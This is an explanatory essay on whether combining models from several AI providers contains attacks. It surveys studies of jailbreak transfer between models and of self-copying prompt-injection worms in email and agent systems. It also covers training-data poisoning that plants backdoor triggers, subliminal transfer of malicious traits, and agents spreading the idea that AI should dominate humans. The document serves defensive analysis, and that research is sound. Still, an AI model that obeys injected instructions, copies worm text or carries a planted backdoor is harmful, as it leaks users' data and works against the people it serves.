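Many models accept pictures as well as text, and a specially altered picture can jailbreak them. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tried to make such pictures transfer among more than 40 open models. Every picture worked on the model it was made for but had little or no effect on others. A picture developed using eight models at once worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

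The researchers found that attacks transferred partially, and only between very similar models. When models had started from identical parts and their training data overlapped, an image made to attack one raised the harmfulness score of the others' answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made for. Training a single model for two more rounds on the same data also weakened the attack, leaving the score at about 40%, compared with 30% without an attack. Images made for eight models that were all very similar to the target did transfer well. The researchers said they had not shown that transferable image attacks are impossible.

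Gupta and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later proposed an explanation. All language models receive text in the same form, but in the type of model that Schaeffer's group tested, a component converts each picture into the model's own internal numbers, called its representation. An attack through a picture therefore acts on something that differs from model to model.

A proof for a simple case shows that attacks on a model's input can transfer to another model even when attacks on its internal representation do not. In this case, two networks always give the same output for the same input, but one network's internal representation is a random rotation of the other's. An attack on the input works equally well on both. When an attack targets the representation of one, its effect on the other is, on average, only about √(2/(π*H*)) as large, where *H* is the number of dimensions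 in the representation. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1.2%, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction. In experiments with eight language models, attacks on the internal representation also mostly failed to transfer.

More recent image attacks have done better. *Defense-to-Attack* (2025) used open models to make pictures that succeeded against Google's Gemini 36% to 58% of the time, compared with 1% to 5% for a basic attack. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a single picture for all requests and succeeded 32% of the time on average against closed commercial models, though it left out the most harmful requests. These results are compatible with the explanation by Gupta and colleagues, which allows such attacks to transfer between models with similar enough representations. The failures of 2024 therefore look more like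 a limit of the methods used then than a lasting protection.

### What makes two models fail alike

The best-tested cause of attacks working across models is similarity between the models' internal representations. Angell and colleagues ran 10,329 jailbreak attempts on 20 open models from three companies, with ten responses to each. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represented 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others whose representations in a model were closest to it, then checked how much the two models' lists overlapped.

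The more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No very similar pair showed weak prediction, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong prediction, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for transfer. This measure is better evidence than a plain transfer rate because it depends on which attacks succeed on the target, not how many, so a model doesn't score higher just because almost every attack works on it.

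To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues took three pairs of models from different companies and trained one model in each pair (the student) on the other's (the teacher's) answers to 52,000 harmless requests. The largest increase in similarity score was from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the teacher, although the training data included none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests. Ruling out that extra training alone has this effect would require a comparison with students trained on an unrelated model's answers.

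An attacker who can only buy access to a commercial model could therefore use harmless questions to turn an open model into a better stand-in for it. A company that trains its model on a competitor's answers may also make the two models more likely to fail against the same attacks.

A common origin has a similar effect, and companies often build products on the same open model. *One Leak Away* (2025) used the internal representations of such a base model to predict whether a jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned version. The predictions were right about 75% of the time, even for versions not used to develop the method.

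Models from one developer also tend to be vulnerable to the same attacks. In *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), an attacker trained against a small Qwen model succeeded 64% of the time on a much larger Qwen model, but 43% to 45% of the time on models from OpenAI and Meta. Such differences may again be partly due to some targets being easier to attack. An attacker trained against one of Google's open models succeeded 70% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but one trained against a mixture of models succeeded 78% of the time.

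Shared training data is another plausible cause, but it is harder to test because companies don't publish all their training data. Gupta and colleagues trained ten small image classifiers of the same design on the same pictures, with different random starting points. Altered pictures that fooled some of the classifiers worked almost as well on the rest. Sharing data and design can therefore be enough for attacks to transfer between small models, but commercial language models differ in both.

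The evidence that attacks transfer because of similar safety training is the weakest. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that one template worked on nine models because companies teach models to follow instructions in similar ways, but they did not test this. Schaeffer and colleagues compared models with and without safety training, but their image attacks failed to transfer in either case. Angell and colleagues measured similarity between models using only harmless prompts, so that refusals could not affect the measurement, and it still predicted which jailbreaks would transfer. If transfer also depends on similarities that don't come from safety training, giving each model different safety training would only partly prevent it.

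## Would using several AI providers contain an attack?

A multi-vector worm carries different methods for different targets. Conficker B overcame a real difference between machines by guessing passwords on patched ones, where its exploit failed. A transferable attack, by contrast, is one method that works on many models. If a single prompt injection succeeds on models from five companies, those models share a weakness, and using all five does not provide five different defenses against it.

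Adding an unrelated operating system forces a worm's author to find another exploit, but adding a fourth AI provider creates no extra work for an attacker whose prompt already works on that provider's model. Relying on a single prompt has one disadvantage, which is that the attacker has no fallback if it stops working, whereas a worm that loses one vector can still spread through the others. But each company has to repair its own model, so no one patch can stop the prompt everywhere.

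The closer AI counterpart of the worm is an attacker who tries several attacks, at least one suited to each model or product. Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper*, a post on a security research blog, describes a demonstration virus that works this way. A single text contained conditional instructions for several AI coding agents, so that each agent would follow its own part and trigger a flaw in its own product. The vendors have since patched those flaws. Because each product needed its own instructions, a patch from one vendor would have protected only that vendor's users.

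### Three models that each fail 20% of the time

Suppose the example office uses models from three companies to handle its email, and an attacker sends a message with a hidden instruction. Suppose also that each model obeys such instructions 20% of the time. If the models fail independently, all three obey in 0.8% of cases (0.2³), and at least one obeys in 48.8% (1 − 0.8³).

Now suppose that the failures are linked. When one model fails, each of the others also fails in 60% of cases, and when two fail, the third fails in 80%. All three then fail in 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 9.6%, of cases. Each pair fails together in 12% of cases, so at least one model fails in 3 × 20% − 3 × 12% + 9.6%, or 33.6%. The correlation between any two models is 0.5 by Alotaibi and Ahmed's formula.

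| | Three identical models | Three independent models | Three models with linked failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three fail | 20% | 0.8% | 9.6% |
| At least two fail | 20% | 10.4% | 16.8% |
| At least one fails | 20% | 48.8% | 33.6% |
| Average share of models that fail | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The protection depends on how the firm combines the models. If all three must approve an email before it is sent, the attack succeeds only when all three fail. The firm would then be 25 times as safe as with a single model if the models fail independently, but only about twice as safe if their failures are linked. If two approvals are enough, models with linked failures would make the firm hardly any safer than a single model would.

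If any one of the three models can send email alone, the firm is worse off than with a single model. Linked failures help here, because the models tend to fail at the same times. If the firm instead gives each model a third of the mail, the average loss stays at 20%. The firm will rarely lose everything but will more often lose something, which is the same tradeoff that software variants offer.

Real models are not equally resistant, which makes the choice of arrangement more important. An attack can succeed no more often than it does against the most resistant model if all the models must agree, but it succeeds at least as often as it does against the weakest if any one may act. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, the attack success rate was 0.5% against the most resistant model and 8.5% against the least. If those rates applied to a single attack, a firm using these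 two models would face a risk of at most 0.5% if both had to agree and at least 8.5% if either could act alone.

An attacker who has a separate attack for each model can defeat a defense that requires the models to agree, even if no attack transfers from one model to another. Suppose there are three models, each attack works on its own model 80% of the time, and the attacker puts all three attacks in the same email, much as AgentHopper combined its instructions. If the attacks don't interfere with one another, all three models fail 51% of the time. Requiring agreement therefore works well against an attack that succeeds on one model, but poorly against an attacker who has prepared for every model that votes.

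Requiring all three models to approve each request also blocks legitimate work. If each model wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate requests, independently of the others, together they block 14%. The models also have to judge separately, because if the second model reads the first one's explanation of why an email should be sent, that explanation may pass the attack on.

### Models often make the same honest mistakes

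The 60% and 80% in the example are assumptions, but there is good evidence that language models' ordinary errors coincide. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards, with 349 and 71 models, and on a résumé-rating task. When two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer.

Shared origins explain some of this agreement. Two of Meta's Llama models, one built on a close relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. But the rate was 99.9% for Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A buyer who chose those two for variety would have gotten almost no variety. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so a firm that picks the best model from each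 company may get less variety than one that picks at random.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors affect majority voting. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

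All 15 models were therefore wrong on 1.6% of the questions. Even if each model had been wrong half the time, all 15 would have missed a question only about once in 33,000 if their errors were independent. Some questions are evidently hard for all of the models, as Knight and Leveson suspected parts of their programming problem were.

Shared errors on an exam don't prove that models share weaknesses to attack. But an attack is in one way more dangerous to a vote among models than an ordinary mistake, because the attacker chooses the outcome, such as a payment to a particular account, and the models that fall for the attack all give that answer. Models that make ordinary mistakes may give different answers, which lets the user see that something is wrong.

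### Prompts that copy themselves

An AI worm can consist entirely of text. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built one called Morris II to target email assistants that store incoming messages and look up relevant ones when drafting a reply. The infected email contained instructions for the model to copy those instructions into its reply, along with any email addresses and phone numbers it had seen. The recipient's assistant then stored that reply and could pass the worm on when replying to the next person who wrote.

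The same text worked on both Gemini Pro and ChatGPT 4.0, though not equally well in every setting. The researchers tested it separately on each model, using 50 real emails. When the assistant gave the model five or ten stored emails, both models copied the text and leaked data every time, but the lookup picked the infected email for only 5% to 10% of replies. With 35 to 50 stored emails, the lookup usually found it, but Gemini's success rate fell to between 0% and 30%, while ChatGPT's was between 30% and 50%.

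According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, an updated study used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one generated message in five infected a new assistant. These were laboratory tests and don't show that such a worm has spread through public email.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a worm on more models. The worm targeted OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI agents that has more than 40,000 active installations. Each agent reads a file of standing instructions when it starts. An infected agent gets another agent to add the worm's text to its own file. The new victim runs the attacker's commands every time it starts and passes the text on in its chat channels.

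The worm had three vectors: a link to a web page, an add-on package from OpenClaw's public marketplace, and a direct message containing the text. A trial counted as a success only if the victim saved the text, ran the commands and passed the worm on.

| Model | Company | Web link | Add-on package | Direct message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | MiniMax | 66% | 91% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 73% | 89% | 71% |
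| GLM-5 | Z.AI | 39% | 90% | 39% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | Nvidia | 42% | 87% | 39% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 37% | 53% | 31% |
| Average | | 51% | 82% | 55% |

AgentWorm has three vectors, but it barely needed more than one against different models. The add-on package worked on every model and, used alone, succeeded in 82% of trials. Choosing the best vector for each model would have raised that to only 83%. Trying all three in turn might have done better, but that can't be determined from these figures.

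The results also suggest that mixing models would slow the worm compared with using only the weakest model, but speed it up compared with using only the strongest. Zhang and colleagues assume that each infected agent meets five others per round, which gives a reproduction number of 4.2 if every agent runs on MiniMax's model and 2.0 if every agent runs on Moonshot's. An equal mixture of the five models tested would give about 3.1, if success depends only on the receiving agent's model. The number would fall below 1 only if the attack succeeded less than 20% of the time, and it succeeds more often than that against all five models.

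Differences in the surrounding software gave more protection, at least at first. The original worm did not work on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program that scans add-on packages and loads their full contents only when needed. To attack this second platform, the researchers had to rewrite the package to pass the scanner, as a worm's author would. The rewritten package succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the same vector and model on OpenClaw.

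However, Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, report a worm that spread unchanged between different agent programs through a shared chat channel. It infected three agents in a row without human help. They also report 100% success in tests on both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are small, older models, so the results are weak evidence of how a current leading model would respond. Zha and Wang leave a wider comparison to a later version of their paper.

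In some experiments, whether an idea spread between agents depended on the model they ran on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to recruit others. They gave one agent in a six-member programming team such an idea and checked whether the rest adopted it. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread in teams running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not in teams running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas, such as concern for whales, spread more easily.

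In a mixed team, the immune agents would probably have blocked some routes between the others, which is how host diversity is meant to work. But those models were immune because they resisted the idea, and a team of only those models would have been safer than a mixture. A short warning in the agents' instructions also stopped nearly all the spread. But against AgentWorm, the strongest written warning lowered the success rate only from 65% to 37%. The worm's text was in the same trusted file as the warning, and models often followed the more specific of the two.

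*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes the attack that comes closest to needing a separate exploit for each model. The simulated assistants never communicate directly, but their users exchange documents. An infected document contains an instruction for the assistant to remember to send everything it writes through the attacker's server, which adds a new copy of the attack. The researchers tuned the wording separately for each target model, and some models took much more effort than others. In the larger simulations with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the attack reached 60% to 80% of the agents, in chains of up to eight steps.

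This attacker might therefore need three wordings for an office that uses three providers. Judging from the design, though, the attacker's server could presumably add all three to every document, which would make the attack much like a multi-vector worm. Preventing assistants from sending documents to unknown servers would stop this method of copying, whichever model they use.

Most of these experiments used one model at a time. They show that the same text can infect different models, but not that it would survive being passed from one to another. It probably would if the agents only share a link or the name of a package, since every victim then receives an identical copy. When AgentWorm's victims had to write out the text themselves, it became vaguer with each step, and chains averaged 3.0 infections instead of the 4.8 with packages. When one company's model writes the copy, it might leave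 out wording that the attack needs to infect another company's model.

### Attacks that don't have to fool a second model

Different models often use the same tools, and an attacker who takes over a tool may not have to deceive any model. LiteLLM is a free Python library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface, so firms that use several providers have a particular reason to install it. On March 24, 2026, two versions of it contained code that stole passwords, cloud credentials and the keys that give programs access to online services. LiteLLM gets more than 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post from Mozilla.ai.

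OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports more than 2,500 affected organizations. A firm that kept its keys for three AI companies on one affected machine could have lost all three at once through LiteLLM, the tool that made it easy to use several providers.

A shared login lets an attacker bypass differences between models, just as it does with differences between operating systems. If all three of the office's agents use the same email login, the attacker needs to get it from only one of them.

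Common hosting is another possible weakness. Some cloud companies sell access to several developers' models through a single account. An attacker who took over that account could presumably use or disable all of them, and a failure of the cloud service could stop them all at once. This is inferred from how such services work, not from a known attack.

Models from different companies may also read the same false information. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined 15 published designs for AI trading systems and found that 14 of them read news. One false report can mislead many such agents at the same time without any agent infecting another. This requires no jailbreak, because the agents are designed to react to news. A second provider helps only if its model discounts the report or checks it against other sources.

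An attacker could reach several companies even earlier by planting documents on public websites that the companies use for training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how many documents this would take. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, so that a model would behave normally until given the trigger phrase and then produce gibberish.

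About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Training on more clean text therefore did not dilute the attack, contrary to what people had assumed.

If several companies collect text from the same websites, the same 250 documents could in principle give all their models the same backdoor. This too is an inference, because the study did not poison several companies' commercial models. Those models are probably much larger, and their developers may filter out suspicious documents. In a related test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Producing gibberish is also a much simpler behavior than sending money to an attacker. But if the attack worked, the attacker would need only one trigger for all the affected models, and buying from more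 companies would give no protection.

### Hidden traits that needed the same base model

Differences between models did protect them from one kind of attack through training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that one model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. They told a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those numbers. The later journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports that the student named owls as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

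Harmful traits could pass in the same way. When earlier training had made the teacher malicious, about 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were malicious, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different base models, the models from which further training starts. It did not pass reliably between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. It also failed between most pairs of the four OpenAI models tested. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same initial settings. Whether two models came from the same company was therefore a poor guide to whether the effect would pass between them.

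Cloud and colleagues prove that when a teacher and student start from identical internal settings and a small training step changes the teacher, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output moves the student's settings in a direction that does not oppose the teacher's change and almost always brings the student closer to it. This holds even if the output is on an unrelated subject. The proof doesn't apply if the two start from different settings. Like an exploit written for one processor, the numbers depend more on the host than a command in plain English does.

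*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) adds that the signal has components specific to each model, so it can transfer to other models but does so less reliably. *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that hidden training signals can also carry a backdoor or a tendency to hack, but the result depends heavily on the exact setup. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) altered the method so that hidden preferences passed between different companies' models.

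This protection is therefore real but limited. A firm gets none of it from two products built on the same open model, even if different companies sell them. AI companies may also weaken it, because they often train models on other models' answers. In experiments with small image classifiers, a student that had first learned to imitate the teacher's starting behavior could pick up the hidden signal even without sharing the teacher's initial settings.

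### What a second provider still adds

When somebody discovers an attack, providers fix their models at different times. The effect depends on how a firm combines the models. If all three must agree before acting, the first provider's fix protects the firm. If any one can act alone, the firm stays exposed until the last provider fixes its model. If each model handles a third of the work, the exposed share shrinks with each fix.

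A second provider can also keep a firm working. If an attack or an outage makes one model unusable, the firm can move its tasks to another, just as defenders in Chen, Cam and Xu's simulations replaced software that was under attack. This works only if the firm has already tested the tasks on the replacement and the replacement can withstand the same attack. Switching models can't recover data that an agent has deleted or sent to a stranger, so the firm also needs backups and limits on what its agents can do.

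But each provider also adds an account, a key and usually another set of connections to the firm's email and files. If all three agents can read the client list, an attacker has three chances to steal it. Schneier warned of the same problem in mixed networks.

A firm can avoid most of that drawback by using the second model only as a check. One model reads the email and proposes an action, and a model from another company approves or rejects it but has no login, no tools and no access to the client list. In the three-model example, two models fail together 4% of the time if their failures are independent and 12% if they are linked, compared with 20% for one model. The checker may do better if it receives only the proposed action, such as the amount and recipient of a payment, because the attacker's email then never reaches it directly.
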